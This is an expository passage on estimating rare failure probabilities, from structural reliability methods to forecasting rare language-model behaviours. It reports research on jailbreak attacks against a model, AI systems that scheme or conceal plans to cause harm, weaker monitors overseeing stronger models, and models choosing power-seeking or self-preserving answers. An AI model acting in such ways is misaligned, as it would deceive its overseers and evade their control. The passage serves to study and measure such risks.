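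### One load and one resistance

Suppose a steel rod can carry a load R with mean 350 kilonewtons and standard deviation 30, and the actual load S has mean 200 and standard deviation 20. R and S are independent and Gaussian. The rod fails when S reaches R, so g = R − S.

The difference between two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. Here it has mean 150 and standard deviation √(30² + 20²) ≈ 36.1, so failure begins 150/36.1 ≈ 4.16 standard deviations below the mean. This number is the reliability index, β, and the failure probability is

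P = Φ(−β) = Φ(−4.16) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable (a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is below x. Engineers also use the formula in reverse. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) defines β as −Φ⁻¹(P), so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to an index of 6.0.

The index is also the shortest distance from the origin to the limit state when R and S are measured in standard deviations from their means, as u_R and u_S. The limit state is then the straight line 150 + 30u_R − 20u_S = 0, and its nearest point to the origin is (−3.46, 2.31), at a distance of 4.16. This is the design point, the most likely combination of conditions at which the rod fails. The resistance and the load are both about 246 kilonewtons there. Failure is much more likely to come from a moderately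 weak rod under a moderately heavy load than from the load alone, which would have to be 7.5 standard deviations above its mean.

The design point also shows which uncertainty matters most. Resistance accounts for 69% of the squared distance and load for 31%. Engineers call these shares importance factors, and *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes them as a by-product of the method.

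### The first-order reliability method

Real limit states involve more variables, which need not be Gaussian, and their boundaries are usually curved. The first-order reliability method reduces such a problem to the simple one above. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) traces it to Hasofer and Lind's work of 1974 and Rackwitz and Fiessler's of 1978. It has four steps:

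1. Transform the variables into independent standard normals. If F is the cumulative distribution of an independent variable X, its transformed value is u = Φ⁻¹(F(X)). A wind speed at its 99th percentile, for example, becomes 2.33 whatever the distribution of wind speeds.
2. Find the design point. The density of standard normals falls with distance from the origin, so the most likely point of failure is the nearest one. A search algorithm looks for it by following the slope of g.
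3. Replace the boundary with a flat surface that touches it at the design point.
4. Measure the distance β from the origin to the design point, and take Φ(−β) as the failure probability.

Measuring β as a distance is useful because β then depends only on where failure begins. The conditions R − S ≤ 0 and R/S ≤ 1 describe the same failures, so they have the same design point and the same β.

For the rod, the flat surface is the true boundary and the answer is exact. When the boundary is curved, the second-order reliability method adds a correction. Karl Breitung derived the usual formula in 1984:

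P ≈ Φ(−β) / √[(1 + βκ₁)(1 + βκ₂) … (1 + βκₙ₋₁)]

Here n is the number of variables, and the κs are the curvatures of the boundary at the design point, positive where it bends away from the origin.

*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) applies the correction to a case simple enough to check by direct calculation. Failure occurs when the product of two standard normal variables exceeds a constant. If the constant is 6, the two design points are at about (2.45, 2.45) and (−2.45, −2.45). Each is at distance β ≈ 3.46 from the origin, and the curvature at each is 1/β.

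| Estimate | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Flat surface at one design point | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Flat surfaces at both | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| With curvature correction, at both | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Exact value | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The corrected estimate is only about 2% too high, and it uses just the position and curvature of the boundary at two points. Finding only one of these points would halve the estimate.

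### A sphere in 100 dimensions

The same method can be badly wrong when there are many variables. Suppose a system has 100 independent standard normal variables and fails at any point more than 12.2 from the origin. The true failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻³. The nearest failures are 12.2 away, so the flat-surface estimate is Φ(−12.2), or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁴, which is too low by 31 orders of magnitude.

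Breitung's correction doesn't help because the boundary bends towards the origin with curvature −1/β in all 99 directions. Every factor 1 + βκ is therefore zero, and the formula divides by zero.

The origin is the most likely point, but hardly any draws fall near it. The square of each variable averages 1, so a typical draw of 100 variables is about √100 = 10 from the origin, and the standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.7. A distance of 12.2 is just over three standard deviations above the typical distance. Any particular point that far out is extremely unlikely, but a draw can be that far out in an enormous number of directions. The flat-surface estimate includes only the failures beyond one plane. Accounting for the whole probability would take at least 7 × 10³⁰ such planes, even if no failure lay beyond more than one of them.

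The error grows steadily with the number of variables. In each row below, the radius of the sphere gives a true failure probability of about 10⁻³:

| Variables | Radius of the sphere | Flat-surface estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 12.2 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The error comes from a boundary that curves in many directions at once, and having many variables isn't enough to cause it. For example, if failure means that the sum of 100 standard normals exceeds 41.6, the boundary is flat, its distance from the origin is 4.16, and the method gives the exact probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

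Even a very slight bend in the boundary can make the flat-surface estimate much too low. For example, a boundary might lie 4.16 from the origin along the first variable and curve towards the origin in the other 99 directions, with a radius of curvature of 100. It would look flat in any one direction, but the small effects add up, and the true failure probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, eight times the flat-surface estimate. The importance factors would not reveal the error, because they attribute 100% of the failure to the first variable. Breitung's formula is accurate in this case.

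With 10,000 variables and the same slight curvature, almost every draw would fail. The design point would still be 4.16 from the origin, so the flat-surface estimate would remain 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung's formula would give about 10⁸⁷, although a probability can't exceed 1.

The distance from the origin to the nearest failure becomes much less informative about the failure probability as variables are added. With two variables, if no failure is closer than 6, the failure probability cannot exceed e⁻¹⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. With 512 variables, a typical draw is nearly 23 from the origin, so the failure probability could be almost anything even if no failure is closer than 6.

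Engineers know about this problem. *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (Katafygiotis and Zuev, 2008) uses the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussian space to explain how several standard methods perform. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* notes that the first-order method may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems, but that the method itself provides no way to tell how accurate its answer is.

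One can check the flat approximation to the surface by importance sampling, with a proposal centred on the design point. *Important sampling in high dimensions* examines why this is difficult with many variables. The proposal must have nearly the same spread as the original distribution. If it is 10% too narrow in every direction, the average squared weight rises by a factor of about 17 with 100 variables and about 2 × 10¹² with 1,000.

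### Subset simulation

Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, conclude that some simulation methods do cope with many variables. The best known is subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). It is a form of splitting in which g is the progress measure. A set of loads and strengths has no trajectory to continue, so the method makes new samples by changing old ones slightly:

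1. Draw N sets of conditions at random and calculate g for each.
2. Choose a threshold so that a tenth of the sets have g below it, and keep those.
3. From each survivor, take a random walk through similar sets of conditions, refusing any step that takes g above the threshold, until there are N sets again. A further acceptance rule keeps the sets in proportion to their original probabilities.
4. Repeat until the threshold would reach zero. The estimate is 1/10 for each threshold used, multiplied by the fraction of the last N sets that fail.

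The 100-dimensional sphere is easy for this method. It would place thresholds at distances of about 10.9 and 11.7 from the origin, and about 11% of the sets beyond the second threshold would also be beyond 12.2. Multiplying 1/10 × 1/10 × 0.11 gives the right failure probability, and no step depends on the shape of the boundary at one point.

The method depends on g falling along the routes that lead to failure. Breitung constructed counterexamples in which it doesn't, and *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) measured the effect in one of them. That example has two standard normal variables, and the system fails if the first reaches 4 or the second reaches 5. The first route is about 110 times more likely. But g falls steeply as the second variable rises from 0 to 2, and very slowly along the first route until just before failure. The early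 thresholds therefore favour samples on the less likely route, and in a typical run no samples are left on the more likely one.

The true probability is 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. With 500 samples per level, the average over 10,000 runs was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, but the typical error of a single run was 1.9 orders of magnitude. The relative error was 2.9, slightly worse than the 2.6 that plain sampling would give for the same number of calculations.

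To fix this, Kanjilal and Bect divide the space into sectors and give each its own thresholds. The typical error fell to 0.5 orders of magnitude when they drew the dividing line between the two routes, but stayed at 1.9 when one sector contained all of the likelier route and half of the other. So the method works best when the user already has some idea where the routes are.

Rewriting g as the smaller of 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂ would also solve the problem. This function is zero or less for exactly the same failures, and it would lead most samples in the right direction. Engineers can choose between such functions in practice, and *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, by Yang, Cao and colleagues, studies how much the choice matters when a system has several components. Physics determines which states fail, but subset simulation also depends on the values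 of g elsewhere, which are partly a modelling decision.

### What engineers know about a structure

These methods need a mechanical model that can calculate g for any set of conditions, though the model doesn't have to describe every bolt. In a typical structure, stresses change smoothly with loads and dimensions, so the boundary is smooth. Engineers usually know the main ways a frame or a beam can fail, and they can look for a design point for each. A separate problem is that they have to trust the assumed distributions far from the mean.

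Often only a few of a model's many variables matter. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies the first-order method to a slope whose soil strength varies from place to place. The researchers describe this variation as a sum of random patterns, and five of the patterns account for 78% of the squared distance to the design point. Their main model didn't give the gradient of g directly, so they fitted three simpler functions to 500 simulated cases and searched those for the design point instead. The three estimates of the failure probability were between 0.107 and 0.130, all consistent with plain sampling. Because failure was common here, the agreement is little evidence of how well the method would do at 10⁻⁶.

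### Design points of image classifiers

A neural network meets some of these requirements better than a bridge does. It is its own exact model, and software can calculate the slope of any output with respect to any input. Image classifiers also have a natural limit state. If we add Gaussian noise to every pixel of an image that the network labels correctly, g can be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The noise is already a set of independent normal variables, so the design point is the smallest change to the image that makes the network misclassify it. Security researchers call such a change an adversarial example and have many algorithms for finding one.

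A nearby adversarial example doesn't mean that random noise is likely to cause an error. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 per pixel typically moves the image a distance of 2.8. If the boundary were flat and only 0.5 away, the noise would cross it with probability Φ(−5), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷, because very little of the movement would be toward the boundary.

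In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested the approach on a small MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons. Such a network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, so an exact optimisation can find its design points in order of likelihood. Finding the first 100 took a week, and the researchers expect there are many more.

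They then used importance sampling with proposals centred on between one and 41 of these design points. The number of points made no noticeable difference to the estimates, which agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to count. One point was enough, even though the network had a huge number of them. The researchers prove that this should happen under standard large deviations conditions, but they also warn that the estimates could be too low. In the rarest cases they tested, they had no independent value to compare the estimates with.

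Failure probabilities have been harder to estimate for larger networks. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial examples to guide the sampling and compare the results with those of the first- and second-order methods. Their method is accurate on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, but it depends on how good the adversarial examples are and cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet. Splitting scales better, and Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, report that it is efficient on large image networks.

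*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) includes a benchmark in which random changes to an image network's weights occasionally make it much less accurate. The benchmark uses a first-order approximation of the loss because each evaluation of the real network takes a lot of computation. It therefore tests how well a sampler handles the approximation, but doesn't measure how often the network itself would fail.

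### Text has no natural distances

Text has no built-in geometry in which to look for a nearest failure, but it can still formally be transformed to standard normal variables. One can list the model's vocabulary in some order, divide the number line into intervals with the same probabilities as the tokens, and draw one standard normal variable per token, choosing the token whose interval it falls in.

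Suppose that a harmful token has a probability of 10⁻⁹. If it comes last in the list, the model picks it when the variable exceeds 6.0, and the first-order method gives the exact probability. If it comes in the middle, its interval is very narrow and close to zero, so the design point is almost at the origin and the method gives a probability of about one half. The order of the list changes the distance to the design point but not the model's behaviour, so that distance doesn't indicate how likely the token is.

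Activations are a more promising place to look for a smooth boundary. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, return to Wu and Hilton's task of estimating how often a small transformer ranks a target token highest on random inputs. They work with the 512 activations just before the final layer of weights. These determine every logit, so there is an exact limit state, where the target token's logit equals the highest of the others.

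The distribution of the activations is unknown, so Parulekar and Liu fit one to samples after applying a linear transformation that makes the activations uncorrelated. They treat the 512 transformed values as independent and give each a heavier tail than a Gaussian. They then run a method much like subset simulation, using the gap between the logits to measure progress.

On probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the new method's estimates were centred closer to the truth than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which tended to be too high, but they were more scattered from one token to another. Wu and Hilton's importance samplers often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The new method did better or about equally well when errors in both directions counted the same, but worse when underestimates counted much more heavily, as they might in a safety assessment.

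Some of the method's estimates were far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu traced these to the tails of the fitted distribution and ruled out insufficient sampling. This makes the method a trusted approximation. The simulation may be accurate for the fitted distribution, but no weights correct for the difference between it and the network's real distribution, and some of the simulated activations may correspond to no text.

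Most harmful behaviour has no exact limit state, because no single logit marks a response as harmful. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit state function g with a score learned from examples. On MNIST, plain sampling gave an average failure probability of 4.03 × 10⁻³, and the estimates from *SCARCE* were between 4.02 and 4.03 × 10⁻³. Conventional subset simulation, with settings from *SAFARI* (2022), gave 9.6 × 10⁻³, which Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen threshold.

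They then applied the method to a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under attack by another model that tries to get round its safety training. A third model judges whether each response is unsafe. The score comes from the judge's own activations, and a high score defines a stand-in event A for the real failure T. To get from one to the other, Wang and colleagues use

P(T) = P(A) × precision/recall

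where precision is the share of A that consists of real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that fall in A. They measure both on labelled examples.

The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because precision divided by recall equals P(T)/P(A) by definition, so anyone with enough representative labelled examples to measure this ratio could estimate P(T) from the same examples. The failures were also common under attack, with rates of 5% to 25%, and became rare only when the researchers multiplied these rates by an assumed fraction of users who attack the model, such as one in 1,000.

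The correction didn't carry over to a different style of attack. The estimate was wrong by about 42% with the old correction and by 2.9% with one fitted to the new attacks. Wang and colleagues also prove, under an assumption about the estimate at each level, that the result has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times too high. The proof doesn't limit how far the result can be too low, and it is too low when subset simulation loses the main route to failure.

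## Unmodelled causes and unknown conditions of use

The steel rod's failure probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ depends on the assumptions that the load and the resistance are Gaussian and that nobody made a mistake when designing or installing the rod. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the standard behind Europe's structural design codes (the Eurocodes), describes calculated failure probabilities as "only notional values that do not necessarily represent the actual failure rates". Engineers use these probabilities to compare structures and to set the safety factors in codes.

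### The same means and variances with different tails

A few dozen tests give a fair idea of a rod's average strength and its spread, but not of the distribution's shape far from the mean. To see how much the shape matters, we can change only the type of distribution, keeping the means at 350 and 200 kilonewtons and the standard deviations at 30 and 20.

A lognormal variable, whose logarithm is Gaussian, has a shorter lower tail than a Gaussian. A Weibull variable with this mean and spread has a longer lower tail, and engineers often use it for parts that break at their weakest point. The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many values, such as the heaviest load in 50 years, and has a longer upper tail.

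| Resistance | Load | Failure probability | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | Gaussian | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 |
| Lognormal | Gumbel | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 |
| Gaussian | Gumbel | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 |
| Weibull | Gaussian | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 |
| Weibull | Gumbel | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 |

The highest probability is more than 300 times the lowest, and none of these shapes is unusual. According to *EN 1990*, engineers usually take resistance to be lognormal or Weibull. The standard's target values are mostly based on Gaussian loads for simplicity, although it states that extreme value distributions, such as the Gumbel, would be more appropriate.

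For ordinary structural members, the target is an index of 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁵. If the load in the table is the heaviest in 50 years, the rod meets the target only in the first two of the six rows.

Testing more rods would rarely show which distribution is right. In the Gaussian calculation, the most likely failure involves a rod with a strength of about 246 kilonewtons. One rod in 3,800 is weaker than that if strength is Gaussian, one in 44,000 if it is lognormal and one in 260 if it is Weibull. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which publishes a model code for probabilistic design, acknowledges in *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* that results can be very sensitive to the type of distribution and that narrowing down the type takes an unrealistic amount of data.

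The committee's solution is to standardise the types, so that two engineers who analyse the same structure get comparable answers. JCSS's *Reliability* requires engineers who use another type to test it against a representative set of observations.

One could then treat the probabilities as a purely formal score. A code that assumed larger standard deviations and allowed correspondingly higher failure probabilities would lead to the same buildings. JCSS sees advantages in this view but prefers to interpret the probabilities as degrees of belief, which should be right on average over many decisions if engineers' judgements are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall.

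### Mistakes that the calculation leaves out

Changing the distribution does not account for human error. *EN 1990* says that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which the design calculations leave out. JCSS also excludes gross errors from its figures and considers them one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from observed failure rates.

Suppose that one rod in 10,000 is made from the wrong steel and that half of those rods fail. The probability of failure from this cause would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, about three times the calculated 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. A thicker rod might reduce the calculated probability to 10⁻⁹, but if half of the wrong-steel rods still failed, the total would remain about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Like the two-headed coin in the earlier example, the wrong steel is a rare shared cause that limits how low the probability of failure can go.

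Nuclear power gives a rough idea of how much such omissions can matter. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compare the accident record with the Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed analysis of its kind, which predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, there had been three in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000.

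Three accidents are too few for a precise comparison, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of at least three would have been only about 4%. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a cause that such analyses covered. The study did not account for the lack of adequate diagnostic equipment in the control room at Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses at the time did not include.

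New rockets show a similar pattern. Benjamin and colleagues count 21 failures in the first five launches of each of 15 systems, a failure rate of 28%. The long-term rate for a wider group of 19 systems was about 7%. Engineers corrected each cause after a failure revealed it, and the probability of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights for the vehicles the study examined closely. The Delta rocket had fewer unexpected problems at first because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, Thor.

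### How engineers cover the gap

Engineers can build safely with inaccurate probabilities because they mostly use them for comparison. Most of the safety factors in the Eurocodes were calibrated mainly to "a long experience of building tradition". If structures built under the old rules have rarely collapsed, new rules that give about the same reliability index should be about as safe. Even if human error made the true failure rate ten times the calculated one for both old and new structures, matching the calculated rates would still match the true rates. This reasoning works only when the new structures resemble the old ones, including in the mistakes people make when building them.

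In everyday design, engineers do not have to calculate a failure probability. They replace each uncertain quantity with a pessimistic value and check that the structure holds. Under the rules of thumb in *EN 1990*, for a reliability index of 3.8, they take the rod's strength as 0.8 × 3.8 standard deviations below its mean and the load as 0.7 × 3.8 standard deviations above its mean. This gives a strength of 259 kilonewtons and a load of 253 kilonewtons, so the rod passes.

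Inspection also compensates for errors in the model. For fatigue, the gradual growth of cracks under repeated loading, the target index over 50 years ranges from 1.5 to 3.8, depending on how easily people can inspect and repair the part and how much damage it can tolerate. An index of 1.5 corresponds to a calculated failure probability of nearly 7%, which would be alarming if nobody could find and repair a crack in time.

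The European Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed structural members designed under 20 countries' national versions of the Eurocodes. Their reliability varied fairly widely and was sometimes below the target level.

Structural engineers can rely on a partial model partly because they know the conditions of use or can bound them. They have long records of wind and snow, and they can post a weight limit on a bridge. They can also rely on it because safety margins, inspection and calibrated codes compensate for many of its errors.

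### The Space Shuttle

NASA had a much shorter record to calibrate against, and its managers disregarded part of it. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger, which broke up during launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman found that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from working engineers' figure of about 1 in 100 to management's 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

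Solid-fuel rockets like those that helped lift the shuttle had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25, which suggested a much higher risk. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which seems to treat the need for safety as evidence that the vehicle was safe.

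Management also misused the idea of a safety margin. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the rockets to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, the seal had failed only when cut one radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The officials' formula for the erosion was a curve fitted to data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted.

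The shuttle fleet flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, according to NASA's *The Space Shuttle*. NASA lost two spacecraft with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. That is one loss in about 68 flights, although with only two losses the average risk could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100,000, and 39% if it had been 1 in 100.

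More careful analyses also varied. Benjamin and colleagues list estimates of 1 in 35 from 1983, 1 in 131 from 1995, 1 in 234 from 1998, and 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 from 2003 to 2010. A later calculation, using everything NASA had learned from the whole programme, put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk fell only slightly over the first 25 flights but eventually fell by almost a factor of ten.

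Every crew returned safely from the first 24 flights, but from that record NASA could conclude only that the risk was probably below about 1 in 8 per flight. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, as later calculated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 12%, so either NASA was fairly lucky or the calculated risk was somewhat too high.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have given. The missing risk came from known causes whose likelihood NASA had badly underestimated. Before the accidents, people there knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend adding a margin to calculated risks, especially for new technology and projects under time pressure.

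### Prompts as conditions of use

A language model's conditions of use include the prompts people send. The methods tested earlier take the prompt or the distribution of prompts as given, but in deployment someone has to find out what that distribution is.

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers this a serious obstacle to useful estimates. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, a prompt has all three with probability (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher.

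This resembles the earlier example of 20 features that might or might not switch on together, but here the correlation depends on what people write, so even a complete understanding of the network might not reveal it. An engineer has the same difficulty with a bridge that can fail only when high wind and heavy traffic occur together. Decades of weather and traffic records help the engineer, but nobody has such records for every combination of prompt properties that could matter.

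According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimator needs no information beyond what the model has learned. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, that pattern is somewhere in its weights, and a good explanation of the model should include it.

This makes more sense for deliberate misbehaviour than for accidents. A model that plans to cause harm when an opportunity arises must be able to recognise the opportunity, and perhaps has some expectation of how often it will come up. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also argues that the information needed for a good estimate must be obtainable, because training selected the network and is therefore an example of an efficient process that had the relevant information. ARC therefore hopes to build its explanation of a network alongside training.

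Matolcsi finds the standard reasonable but doubts that it would help much with accidental failures. A model that occasionally becomes hostile to users probably has no knowledge, in any sense, of how often users will provoke it. An estimate limited to the model's knowledge would therefore be of little use for predicting how often the model will become hostile.

Matolcsi also finds it unclear what it means for a model, or its training process, to "know" a probability, and could not explain the idea even after a year at ARC. One interpretation is that training has shaped probabilities that are implicit in the weights. Another is that a scheming model explicitly estimates its chance of meeting an opportunity. Extracting that estimate would be much like extracting any other belief the model is hiding, and Matolcsi doesn't see how tracking probabilities through the network would help.

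### Changes in the conditions of use

Even a perfect record of past prompts can become outdated. Suppose a certain style of prompt makes up one in 100 million requests and causes harm one time in ten. It contributes 10⁻⁹ to the total probability of harm. If the style becomes popular and makes up one in 10,000 requests, its contribution rises to 10⁻⁵, although the model hasn't changed. Importance sampling would correctly estimate the probability under the old distribution, but its weights can't account for the new distribution unless someone specifies it.

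A developer can reduce this problem by estimating the probability of harm separately for each type of prompt and combining the estimates with current usage figures. This works only if the list of types includes the dangerous ones and the prompts within each type don't change too much.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests estimating the probability under distributions broader than normal use. Adding noise to the training inputs makes the distribution more likely to include a dangerous input, and a uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes any that exist. But most of those inputs are gibberish, so the estimate may be a poor guide to the risk in realistic use. ARC also proposes treating a team of testers as a random process that produces prompts. One could then estimate the chance that the team would ever find a catastrophic prompt, even if it has not found one yet.

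Matolcsi doubts that anyone can easily describe a complicated distribution in which every sample looks realistic. His example is the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". This already seems impossible to estimate reliably, and if the model could search the web, the estimate would also depend on what it found there.

### Recognising the event

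Harmful text is harder to recognise than a collapsed bridge, and a tail estimate requires an automatic detector that can judge a huge number of outputs.

False alarms are a particular problem when the event is rare. Suppose the true probability of harm is 10⁻⁹ and the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a million. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector goes off would be about 10⁻⁶, or 1,000 times too high. If the detector instead had no false alarms but missed half of the harmful outputs, the estimate would be only a factor of two too low. Importance sampling and splitting don't reduce the error from false alarms, because they search for whatever triggers the detector, as happened with the repetitive stories that had high readability scores.

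Missed outputs matter more if the detector always misses the same kind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes using a weaker, trusted AI system to examine the actions of a stronger one. The weaker system could have more time, question the stronger system about its plans, run experiments and flag anything it does not understand. ARC acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a good enough detector this way. The stronger system might find catastrophic actions that the weaker one has no chance of recognising, and some harmless actions might trigger false alarms.

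For ARC's purposes, a detector that catches only a small share of catastrophes could still be useful, because a deceptive model would trigger it more often than a harmless one. But a developer who wants to know the actual probability of harm needs a much better detector. ARC has given detectors lower priority because it thinks the search for a good estimation method is more likely to fail.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

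Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, set aside changes in use and asked whether a small test can predict what happens when many more queries come from the same distribution. They start from the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest values, so they forecast how the highest value grows with the number of queries:

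1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

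The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type here, for which the logarithm of the fraction above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies ln p by the same factor. For example, if the highest p is about 10⁻⁴ among 100 queries and 10⁻² among 1,000, each tenfold increase halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻¹ for 10,000 queries and about 0.3 for 100,000.

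They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries per substance that another model had written. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a keyword within it, which the model's token probabilities give directly. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries to deployments of 10,000 or more, and compared the results with those from a Gaussian fitted to all the scores:

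| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through ten highest scores | Typical error, Gaussian fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a high threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

As with the steel rod, the assumed shape matters enormously. Both methods use the same test queries, but the Gaussian mainly reflects typical ones.

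The errors were also very uneven. Of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The line through the ten highest scores gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the Gaussian, so its errors tended to be overestimates, which are safer.

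In a test closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained a keyword for the substance. The typical error in the highest probability was only a factor of about 1.5, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half 75% of the time. But the keyword test is crude, because it would count a warning that mentioned the keyword as useful and miss correct instructions that avoided it.

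They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, led it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no tested prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than not, forecasts of how many prompts would do so in deployment were typically wrong by a factor of 11. The Gaussian forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

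These results begin a record of how wrong tail forecasts for language models tend to be, which developers would need to choose a margin. But the record covers deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but they also found that the method tended to overestimate more as it extrapolated further.

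Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements near the surface. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above it would not reveal the drop. A rare kind of query could go undetected in the same way. If one query in 100,000 uses a trick that always works, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the ten highest scores would contain no sign of it. But a deployment of 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of including it.

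Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt their queries to the model, and that forecasts may not hold if they do. They propose repeating the forecast during deployment with the queries that users actually send. Like inspecting a bridge for cracks, this could reveal a growing risk before the first serious failure, if the risk grows slowly enough for someone to respond.

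## Failures that were selected or hidden

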